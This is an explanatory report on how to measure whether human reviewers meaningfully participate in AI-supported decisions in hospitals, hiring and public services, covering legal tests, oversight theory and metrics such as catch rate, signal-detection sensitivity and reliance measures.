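# Measuring Meaningful Human Participation in AI-Supported Decisions

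## Participation, speed and compliance are three different things

Hospitals, employers and public authorities increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people. The AI system supplies a score, warning, ranking or recommendation, and a person, the reviewer, then decides or signs off. The reviewer may be a clinician, hiring manager or auditor. The affected person is the patient, worker or applicant whom the decision is about. Organisations and legislators often treat having a reviewer, or "human in the loop", as a safeguard against the system's mistakes.

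Whether human review is a safeguard depends on what the reviewer does. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, similarly says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight is meaningful when it improves decisions and is more than a procedural formality. Judgment is hard to observe, so people tend to use the speed of a process and the number of signatures on it as substitutes because they are easy to measure.

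### A warning in an emergency department

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs and often kills. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied a prediction model called COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, the model uses data on a patient's vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and medicines to calculate the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the risk passes a threshold, a nurse who opens the patient's chart sees a warning and the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that they suspect no infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. The nurse can also leave the chart without answering. If the nurse notifies the doctor, the doctor decides whether to order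 blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics.

Staff can change the result at two points. The nurse can stop the warning by answering "no infection suspected", which silences it for eight hours, and the doctor can decline to treat. Both can also act on a patient for whom no warning has appeared. Their judgment matters because the researchers had set the threshold low enough to pick out 80% of sepsis cases, and earlier work had found that only 20.1% of warnings at that setting were correct. Staff therefore have to identify the roughly four in five warnings that concern patients who are not about to develop sepsis.

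After the launch, nurses answered more than half of the warnings by saying they would notify the doctor, and they left about 5.9% unanswered. Completion of the sepsis "bundle", a set of required tests and treatments with deadlines, reached 53.4%, compared with the 48.4% that a statistical model predicted for the same months without COMPOSER. Among septic patients, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with a predicted 11.4%. The study compared results before and after the launch without randomisation, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

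Even if all of it was real, it would still be unclear how much the nurses used their own judgment. A nurse who pressed "will notify" at every warning would have sped up treatment for septic patients just as well. The lack of judgment would have shown up as needless calls, and perhaps needless antibiotics, for patients without sepsis, but Boussina and colleagues did not evaluate the effect on those patients.

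### A score in a hiring process

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a workplace example in *Meaningful human involvement*. Applicants answer a tool's questions, the software scores the answers, and the recruiting manager sees the answers and an overall mark of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every score. In practice, the manager concentrates on the greens, may review some ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them.

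On paper, the manager could change the result for every applicant. In practice, applicants rated red had no real chance of this, and the ICO concludes that the manager "rubber-stamped" their rejections, meaning that the manager approved the AI output without assessing whether it was right for each case. The same manager can rubber-stamp a red applicant's rejection minutes after carefully considering a green applicant. Participation can therefore vary from one decision to the next, and an organisation cannot settle it once for a whole process. Some employers don't even require a person to click to confirm a rejection. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO warns applicants that a score below a set threshold may lead to rejection before a recruiter can look.

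Suppose an auditor asks for the log six months later. It shows the manager's name, a date and a click for every rejection. If the software also recorded which files the manager opened, the auditor learns a little more, but the manager could have opened a file without reading it. When the ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025, it held meetings, read documents and watched some of the tools in operation rather than relying on logs alone. The ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* (ADM is automated decision-making) reports that most of the employers thought they were unlikely to be automating decisions, but the regulator judged that 16 of them probably were.

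"Workplace audit" can mean an examination of the AI tools that employers use on workers and applicants, as in that inquiry and the ICO's earlier audits of companies that develop recruitment tools, published in 2024. It can also mean an audit or inspection that people carry out with AI help. *The future role of big data and machine learning*, from EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, describes a Norwegian tool that helps labour inspectors choose which companies to visit. Huibregtse's *AI provides innovative ways to improve compliance with labour laws* describes MIRA, a risk-assessment system for the Albanian labour inspectorate. In such inspections, the inspector is the reviewer, and participation means being able to pass over a company that the software ranks high, or visit one that it ranks low, when the inspector's own knowledge gives a reason.

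The affected person can also participate, in a different way from the reviewer. A patient can tell the nurse that the fast heartbeat is an old complaint, and an applicant can ask why the score was low. UK data protection law has long given people subject to significant automated decisions the right to express a view, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Participation by the reviewer does not ensure participation by the affected person, or the reverse. A manager may weigh an application carefully while the applicant never learns that a tool scored it, or an applicant may appeal to a reviewer who rubber-stamps the score. The EDPS also wants workers' representatives and affected communities to have "a seat at the table" when organisations design such systems, but that influence is general. The ICO points out that the managers and psychologists who help to configure scoring models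 do so long before any applicant applies, so their work cannot change the outcome for a particular person.

### Counting speed, signatures and judgment

For measurement purposes, human participation is meaningful when a person assesses the case and can change the decision, and the decision changes when their assessment calls for it. A reviewer who weighs the case and agrees with the AI has participated as fully as one who overrules it. Legal tests are similar to this definition but not identical. Throughput is how many cases an organisation decides in a given time, or how long each one takes. Formal compliance is evidence that a required step took place, such as a signature, a log entry or a published audit, whether or not that step affected the decision.

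Speed can matter a great deal to the affected person. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that sepsis mortality rises about 8% for each hour treatment is delayed, so researchers judge sepsis alerts largely by how quickly treatment follows. In one Thai trial reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. But a required step can be completed quickly and still be wrong for the patient. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a paging system that substantially increased timely completion of the sepsis care bundle. Negative cultures and early withdrawal of antibiotics were frequent, which suggests that many of these patients may not have needed the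 full bundle.

A hypothetical dashboard for one hiring manager shows how participation, speed and compliance can diverge. In January the scoring tool is new. By April the employer has set a daily target and required a sign-off on every file. By July it has dropped the target and rebuilt the screen, which now puts each applicant's answers, CV and certificates on one page and shows the score only after the manager has recorded a view.

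| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications decided per day | 40 | 160 | 60 |
| Decisions with the manager's sign-off | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Applications the manager read and assessed | 75% | 20% | 90% |
| Wrong scores the manager corrected, in a sample of 20 | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Most organisations could fill in the top two rows from their ordinary records, and on those rows April is the best month, with throughput quadrupled and every file signed. The lower rows show that the manager's part in the decisions collapsed over the same period. July is slower than April, but the manager decides 50% more applications than in January, while also reading more of them and correcting more errors. The extra time came from spending less of it searching for documents. Speed and participation compete only when the reviewer would have spent the saved time on judgment.

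Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, was a real case close to the April column. It compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, internal policies and performance targets prioritised volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without proper review.

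Evidence closer to the July column comes from courts. Reviewers in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) checked legal requirements with an AI assistant. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. Unassisted people had scored below the assistant on every requirement, while people working with it scored higher than the assistant alone on most of them. This result concerns accuracy and doesn't show whether people worked faster. In Spatola's own experiments, people who had grown used to direct answers from an AI system became worse at noticing even obvious errors when its guidance later went wrong, which is a reason to keep checking after a good start.

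### Right answers, overrides and automation bias

The bottom row of the dashboard requires somebody to know which scores were wrong. The right answer, established later, is usually called ground truth, but it is less certain than the name suggests. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if the patient had signs of organ damage and clinicians had ordered a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics. The staff's response to a warning therefore helps determine whether the warning counts as correct. The share of correct alerts also depends on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined a different commercial alert in two emergency departments during 2023. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis, but the share of correct alerts was 7.6% when the researchers required sepsis to fall within six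 hours.

The problem is worse in hiring, because a rejected applicant never gets to show how well they would have done the job. The EDPS adds that some tasks have no objective right answer, and for those tasks reviewers need criteria for a good decision.

An override occurs when a reviewer rejects or changes an AI output, and the override rate is the share of outputs overridden. Logs record overrides, but a high rate is not reliable evidence of meaningful participation. A reviewer can override a correct output by mistake, and a manager who rejected every score would reject the right ones along with the wrong ones. A low rate is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the reviewers are passive or that the tool is good.

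One reason for passivity is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. In the emergency department, a nurse might make an error of omission by overlooking a deteriorating patient because the chart shows no warning.

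Automation bias and rubber-stamping overlap but are different. A manager with a target of 160 files a day may rubber-stamp while privately distrusting the tool, and a reviewer may study a case and still defer to the tool. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists, whose task was to read the images, rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the on-screen suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and often wrong, so the drop may be a different size in a clinic. But the experiment shows that time spent looking at a case is weak evidence of independent judgment.

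### Why agreement is hard to interpret

Two managers each reject the same applicant, whom the system has scored red. One reads the answers, finds that the applicant lacks a licence the job requires, and agrees with the score. The other sees the colour and clicks "reject" without reading the answers. The log has the same entry for both. The managers differ in what they would have done if the score had been wrong, which a log of ordinary decisions doesn't record.

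Even with more data, the rate at which people follow a tool's recommendations does not show whether they are exercising judgment. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS observes that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves. If a tool were right in 95 cases out of 100, officers who assessed every case perfectly would follow it 95 times, and so would officers who assessed nothing and changed five cases at random.

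Researchers who study reliance on AI face the same problem in the laboratory. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that agreement alone does not show whether people told good advice from bad or merely happened to agree with the system. One remedy is to record the reviewer's judgment before he or she sees the AI output. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that when this judgment matches the advice, researchers still cannot infer reliance, because the person may have ignored the advice.

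Participation is somewhat easier to establish. A first judgment that matches the output is decent evidence that the reviewer assessed the case rather than agreeing blindly. It doesn't show whether the reviewer would have kept that judgment if the output had disagreed. Finding that out requires observing reviewers when the output is wrong, either by waiting for errors to come to light or by planting them. Airport security already does the latter, using software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable intervals and records which ones the screener misses.

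## What makes a person's involvement meaningful

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law, has defined a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test matters for significant decisions, which have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree, such as rejecting a job application or allocating medical treatment. When applying it, an organisation must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's traits or behaviour, because reviewers often find a profile hard to explain or challenge.

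The consequences of the test have also changed. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it informs the affected person and lets them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It does not have to provide these safeguards when a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Employers therefore have a reason to describe scoring tools as "decision support", and Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many did. Hospitals have more at stake, because they may fully automate significant decisions based on health data only under narrow conditions, such as the patient's explicit consent.

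### Five criteria and how to check them

The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, lists five things that a reviewer should do or have. It says little about how to verify them, but an auditor could check each one:

- The reviewer assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome. The auditor can compare the time of the review with the time the decision took effect.
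- The reviewer is able to influence the outcome. The auditor can enter a different result in a test case and see whether the later steps carry it through.
- The reviewer has the discretion and authority to alter the decision. Written instructions are some evidence of this, and so is the way managers treated staff who overrode the tool in the past.
- The reviewer has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The auditor can ask reviewers when the tool tends to be wrong and compare their answers with its known errors.
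- The reviewer takes into account the data and factors behind the decision. Case notes and records of opened files give some indication, and watching reviewers at work gives a better one.

The ICO says the review must come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Entering the data that the system processes does not count, and neither does configuring the system. Reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about someone. If a manager carefully checks one rejection in twenty, the other nineteen remain solely automated, which is why the draft rules out relying on occasional spot checks. The regulator took a similar view of online advertising in November 2026. It expects more than a review of campaign results after the fact, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

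One of the draft's examples sets a lower standard than its criteria. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning, which the ICO treats as meaningful involvement. But a manager could review the data just by confirming that the system recorded six late arrivals, without asking whether the employee had been at hospital appointments. If those appointments would excuse the lateness, the manager has not assessed whether the warning is right.

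The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO had indicated that it would publish the final version that summer, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). But on 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026). A separate statutory code is not due to take effect until 2027. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), but it still publishes as the ICO.

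### European and Californian rules

The EU kept the older rule, Article 22 of its GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with limited exceptions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under this article, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber had automatically suspended drivers who had low customer ratings or whom it suspected of fraud. The company has appealed. Since the suspensions were automatic, the case does not settle how much human review would have been enough. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to satisfy the safeguards that apply when an exception permits automation.

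The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for recruitment, performance evaluation and allocating work. Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for most workplace uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including many medical devices.

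Under the UK test, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. But under the AI Act, a recruitment tool can be high-risk even when a manager formally makes the final choice, so citing the manager's role helps the employer much less.

California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its sponsors wanted to stop employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based solely on an automated system's output. An auditor could check for this by looking in the personnel file for evidence from another source.

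### Gates, switches and capable overseers

Legal terms such as "solely" do not specify what kind of contribution a person must make. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose describing this contribution by the causal structure of the decision. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without them. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent or change one. This role is corrective, like a switch.

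A manager who must click before the software can reject an applicant is a gate. If the software rejects everyone below a threshold unless a recruiter intervenes within a day, the recruiter is a switch. A manager who clicks without reading is still a gate, even though a gate seems to give the person more control. Baum and Laux therefore argue that a capable overseer with a switch may protect people better than a perfunctory approver. They also point out that an attentive overseer who lets a good output through is valuable in a way the causal record doesn't show, because this person would have stopped a bad one.

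On the causal account, a weekly spot check of rejections cannot help an applicant whom the employer turned away on Monday, but it can lead the employer to correct the tool before the next round. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight of single outputs. In their hospital example, radiologists review the AI's flags on brain scans, while a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and safety officers watch for a decline in the system's performance. A hospital needs both kinds of oversight, and evidence that it has one does not show that it has the other.

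Baum and Laux separate the causal question from a cognitive one, which is whether the reviewer could have reached the same judgment without the system. In their example, long use of an early-warning system has shaped an intensive-care clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, and this influence persists even when the clinician overrides an alert. This complicates using first judgments as a benchmark, because a reviewer who records a view before seeing a patient's score may still have learned from thousands of earlier scores what a risky patient looks like.

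In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues name four conditions an overseer must meet: causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. For example, the sepsis nurse from the San Diego study has causal power if pressing "no infection suspected" silences the warning. The relevant knowledge includes the patient's condition and the fact that most warnings are false. Self-control means being able to act on that knowledge at the end of a long shift. The nurse's intentions fit the role if the aim is to treat the patients who need it, but less well if the aim is to clear the screen.

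An organisation can document causal power and training fairly easily. Self-control and intentions are harder to observe, though workload, fatigue, targets and bonuses give indirect evidence. A manager who loses pay for missing a daily quota has a reason not to look for errors, even if the job description requires it.

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. This differs from meaningful participation because a person can participate meaningfully even when oversight fails. For example, a doctor can study a patient's chart, disagree with a correct warning for considered reasons and make the outcome worse. An organisation that measures only participation or only effectiveness will sometimes draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

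### The affected person and Arnstein's ladder

All of these tests concern the reviewer. The best-known account of participation by the people whom a decision affects comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969. She ranked forms of participation by how much power they gave to residents, on eight rungs:

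| Band | Rungs, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Non-participation | Manipulation, therapy |
| Tokenism | Informing, consultation, placation |
| Citizen power | Partnership, delegated power, citizen control |

Arnstein used "therapy" to mean programmes that treated residents' complaints as a fault in the residents to be cured. Her criticism of consultation is most relevant to AI. Officials held hearings and ran surveys with no assurance that the answers would affect the plan, then measured participation by how many people attended or filled in a form. Those counts measure formal compliance, as this report uses the term. Similarly, an employer can report a high response rate after inviting staff to comment on a scoring tool it has already bought.

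The rights in UK law correspond roughly to the middle of the ladder. Telling an applicant about an automated decision is informing, and receiving the applicant's comments is consultation. The right to contest goes further if the person who hears the challenge can reverse the decision and sometimes does. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, allow a reviewer's involvement to replace the suspect's. If informing a suspect would obstruct an investigation, the police may withhold these rights, provided that they promptly reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The reviewer then has to notice anything the suspect might have pointed out.

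Arnstein wrote about the collective power of neighbourhoods, and her ladder fits individual decisions less well. A competent patient can refuse treatment, but a job applicant cannot reasonably control who gets the job. The higher rungs suit the design stage, when workers or patients might share control over whether to use a tool and for what. In a single case, it is more useful to know whether information from the affected person could change the result and whether they had the chance to give it in time.

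### Opportunity, activity and influence

The legal criteria and the theoretical conditions overlap a good deal and can be grouped under three headings. Opportunity is whether the person had the time, information, authority and skill to assess the case. Activity is whether they examined it. Influence is the effect of their assessment on the outcome, including the effect it would have had if they had disagreed with the system.

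| | Evidence for the reviewer | Evidence for the affected person | Evidence that is too weak alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Minutes available per case, contents of the screen, power to change the result, tested knowledge of the tool | Notice of the AI's role, usable reasons, time and help to respond | A job title, a training certificate or a published right of appeal |
| Activity | First judgments, notes with facts from the file, direct observation | Comments or evidence submitted about the case | A click, an opened file or a delivered notice |
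| Influence | Decisions on cases where the AI was wrong, checked through to the final outcome | Changes that followed from what the person said, with reasons | The override rate or the number of appeals |

Opportunity is the easiest to measure, and it sets a ceiling on activity. Suppose the hiring manager from the earlier dashboard needs six minutes to assess a file properly. In an eight-hour day, the manager can assess at most 80 files. At April's pace of 160 decisions a day, at least half must go through without a proper assessment, even though every file has a sign-off. At July's pace of 60, assessing all of them would take six hours. An auditor can do this calculation without observing anyone, but it can only show that participation was impossible, not that it happened, because a manager with plenty of time may still not read the files.

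Evidence that a person was actively involved must be specific to the case. A note that the applicant's licence expired in March draws on information in the file, so it is better evidence than "reviewed and agreed", which could accompany any file. Software can now write such specific notes too, so an auditor should establish who wrote them.

Influence is the most demanding condition because an investigator needs to know what the outcome would have been without the review. An override is partial evidence of influence, provided that later steps do not reverse the changed decision. If a nurse cancels a warning and a second system calls the doctor anyway, the nurse had no influence on the call. A reviewer's agreement with the AI's output does not show by itself whether the review had any influence, so the investigator also needs cases where the output is wrong.

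Opportunity, activity and influence cannot substitute for one another. A reviewer who changes every tenth output at random has influence without activity, while one who studies each case carefully has no influence if nobody reads their objections. Most of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 concern opportunity, as do three or four of the ICO's five criteria. An organisation could meet all of these opportunity requirements and still have reviewers who approve everything.

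### Whether the law should require oversight

Some researchers doubt that such requirements protect anyone. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools, because the promise of a human check reassures the public and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to front-line staff. Green proposes that, before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

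Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in a *Lancet* Viewpoint, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in the *BMJ*, have also questioned whether these requirements protect patients. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that the problem may worsen with time. AI agents carry out many steps on their own and repeatedly ask the user for approval, so users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. Relying on automation also gives people less practice in the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Most of the evidence in the paper comes from other kinds of automation or from users' own reports, so it is uncertain how quickly a clinician or a hiring manager would lose these skills.

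Regulators accept much of the diagnosis. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently, and the EDPS has described clear failures such as Robodebt. They say review can work when reviewers have time, training and real authority. The court study described earlier supports this, since reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend better support for overseers, including deliberate pauses, staff rotation and practice without the system, rather than giving up on oversight.

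The remaining disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. Under the ICO's draft, an organisation should give its reviewers the right conditions and record their involvement. Under Green's proposal, it would have to show beforehand that reviewers catch errors, and reconsider the tool if they did not. Green has the better argument, because good conditions make successful review more likely, but only testing shows whether a particular group of reviewers notices wrong outputs. His objection counts heavily against using untested oversight to justify accepting a risky tool, though it does not show that oversight is useless where it has passed such a test.

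### Whether accuracy is all that matters

Another claim is that the debate is irrelevant because affected people need correct decisions, no matter who or what makes them. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers correct 20 of those errors but wrongly override 30 correct outputs, leaving 60 wrong decisions. If only accuracy matters, the organisation should remove the reviewers. Experiments have found that people working with an AI system can do worse than the system alone.

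One reply is that somebody must be accountable for a decision, which means giving reasons for it and bearing the consequences if it was wrong. This supports having a responsible person with real control somewhere in the organisation, but does not by itself require a reviewer for every case. Accountability could also rest with the executive who chose the tool. A reviewer who had three minutes and no power to change the result cannot fairly be held accountable for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so.

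Contestability is another reason to involve a person. If the software misreads a certificate and gives an applicant the wrong score, the applicant needs a way to point out the mistake to someone who can correct it, even if the overall error rate is only 5%. This is partly a matter of accuracy, since the applicant has information that the system lacks. It is also a matter of fairness, since the applicant has a claim to a hearing even if hearings do not make decisions more accurate on average. A person could meet that claim by reviewing only the contested cases, as long as applicants learn about the decision and can realistically challenge it. Many applicants never challenge a decision, which is a reason for some review before it takes effect.

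According to the argument from dignity, no process should decide a person's prospects without someone considering them as an individual. This argument is stronger for a dismissal than for a sepsis warning. A patient with a life-threatening infection may reasonably prefer the most accurate process available, even if it is automated, while a worker facing dismissal may want a person to hear their explanation, however accurate the system has been. But a manager who approves the dismissal without reading the case has not considered the worker as an individual either, so the argument does not support that kind of human involvement.

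The claim that only accuracy matters also assumes there is an agreed right answer, and in hiring there often isn't one. An employer choosing between an experienced applicant and a promising one has to decide what the job needs, and the tool's accuracy score already depends on somebody's earlier decision about that. Without the manager in the process, that earlier decision would apply to every applicant.

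## How participation is calculated from decisions

A test of whether reviewers notice wrong outputs produces counts, which researchers turn into about a dozen measures with confusingly similar names. The measures differ mainly in the data they need. Some need only a log of AI outputs and final decisions. Others also need the right answer for each case, and a third group needs the reviewer's first judgment, recorded before the AI output appears.

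### Measures from an ordinary log

Most organisations could calculate two measures today:

- Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the AI output ÷ all decisions
- Override rate = AI outputs that reviewers reject or change ÷ all AI outputs

When every case has an AI output, the two percentages add up to 100%, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting one. Neither depends on whether the AI was right.

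Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no outputs in 1,000 cases and gets 900 of them right. Two teams review the same cases, and each signs every file and overrides 100 outputs. Team A overrides 70 wrong outputs and 30 correct ones, while Team B overrides 10 wrong outputs and 90 correct ones. An auditor with only the log would see no difference between the teams, since both signed every file and overrode 10% of the outputs.

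### Measures that need the right answers

Once somebody has established the right answer for each case, the auditor can calculate two more:

- Catch rate = wrong outputs that reviewers correct ÷ all wrong outputs
- False override rate = correct outputs that reviewers reject ÷ all correct outputs

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 70 of 100 (70%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
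| False override rate | 30 of 900 (3.3%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Final accuracy | 94% | 82% |

For yes-or-no decisions, overriding a wrong output always produces the right answer. Final accuracy therefore follows from the two rates and the AI's own accuracy:

Final accuracy = AI accuracy × (1 − false override rate) + AI error rate × catch rate

Team A's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.967 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 94%. Without overrides, accuracy would have been 90%, so Team A raised it by four percentage points and Team B lowered it by eight. Team B's catch rate and false override rate are equal, but the tool produced nine times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so Team B reversed 90 correct outputs and fixed only 10 wrong ones. With a tool this accurate, reviewers improve on it only if their false override rate is less than a ninth of their catch rate.

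A reviewer who overrides everything has a perfect catch rate, so the two rates should be read together. Even together, they don't show whether reviewers missed an error because they didn't look or because they looked and couldn't tell. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which people can identify, from random errors, which have no identifiable pattern. If a laboratory swaps two blood samples and nothing in the chart reveals it, even an attentive nurse will accept the resulting score, so a low catch rate on such errors is not evidence of rubber-stamping.

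Many studies describe the same facts using the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, over-reliance means accepting a wrong output and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. Over-reliance as a percentage of wrong outputs is 100% minus the catch rate, and under-reliance as a percentage of correct outputs is the false override rate. Team A's over-reliance is then 30% and Team B's is 90%.

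### Signal detection

Comparing two teams is harder when one of them catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. Signal detection theory addresses this by separating people's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their readiness to raise an alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) calls the first sensitivity and the second bias. In reviews of AI outputs, the "signal" is a wrong output. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, accepting it is a miss, and overriding a correct output is a false alarm.

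The usual model assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Across correct outputs, suspicion follows a bell curve. Across wrong outputs, it follows a second curve of the same width, centred higher if the reviewer can tell that something is amiss. The reviewer overrides when suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

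d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 gives 0, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. For Team A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.033) is −1.83, so d′ is about 2.4. For Team B, both rates are 10%, so the two terms cancel and d′ is 0, the result expected if the team had chosen its 100 overrides at random.

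Now suppose that Team A's employer tells it to be more suspicious. The team catches 90 of the 100 wrong outputs, but it also overrides 127 correct ones. Its d′ is still about 2.4, because the reviewers have lowered their threshold for overriding without getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Accuracy falls to 86.3%, below that of the tool alone. However, the team corrects 20 more errors while making 97 more false overrides, so the change is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than about five times as much harm as a false override. That might be true when the error is a missed infection and the false override is an unnecessary blood test.

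In a small test, reviewers may catch every error or never override a correct output, which makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which uses d′ to measure whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, applies a common correction. It adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of signals, and does the same for false alarms. A team that caught all 20 errors would then count as having caught 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%. A d′ for a whole team can also hide large differences between its members, so an organisation with enough cases should calculate it for each reviewer.

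### Adding the first judgment

Catch rates and d′ do not show what the reviewer would have decided without the tool. In these measures, a reviewer who abandoned a right answer because of the AI looks the same as one who would have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer and colleagues consider this difference important, especially ethically. To observe it, they have the person decide, see the AI's advice and decide again, a sequence taken from earlier research on advice.

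Each of the three steps can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table follows the one in Raees and Papangelis, with counts added for 200 hypothetical cases in which a reviewer checks whether an applicant holds a licence the job requires.

| First judgment | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | 10 |
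| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | 0 |
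| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | 130 |

The "appropriateness view" is the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, who count only the cases in which the first judgment and the advice differ. There are 60 of those here, and they yield three measures:

- Switch fraction = cases in which the reviewer switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases in which the first judgment and the advice differ
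- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the reviewer switches from a wrong first judgment to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the reviewer keeps a right first judgment against wrong advice ÷ cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice

The reviewer switched to the AI's answer in 42 of the 60 disagreements, a switch fraction of 70%. In 40 of the 60 disagreements, the AI was right and the reviewer was wrong. The reviewer switched in 30 of those, so RAIR is 0.75. In the other 20, the reviewer was right and the AI was wrong. The reviewer kept the right answer in 8 of those, so RSR is 0.40. This reviewer usually accepted correct advice but also gave up a right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong.

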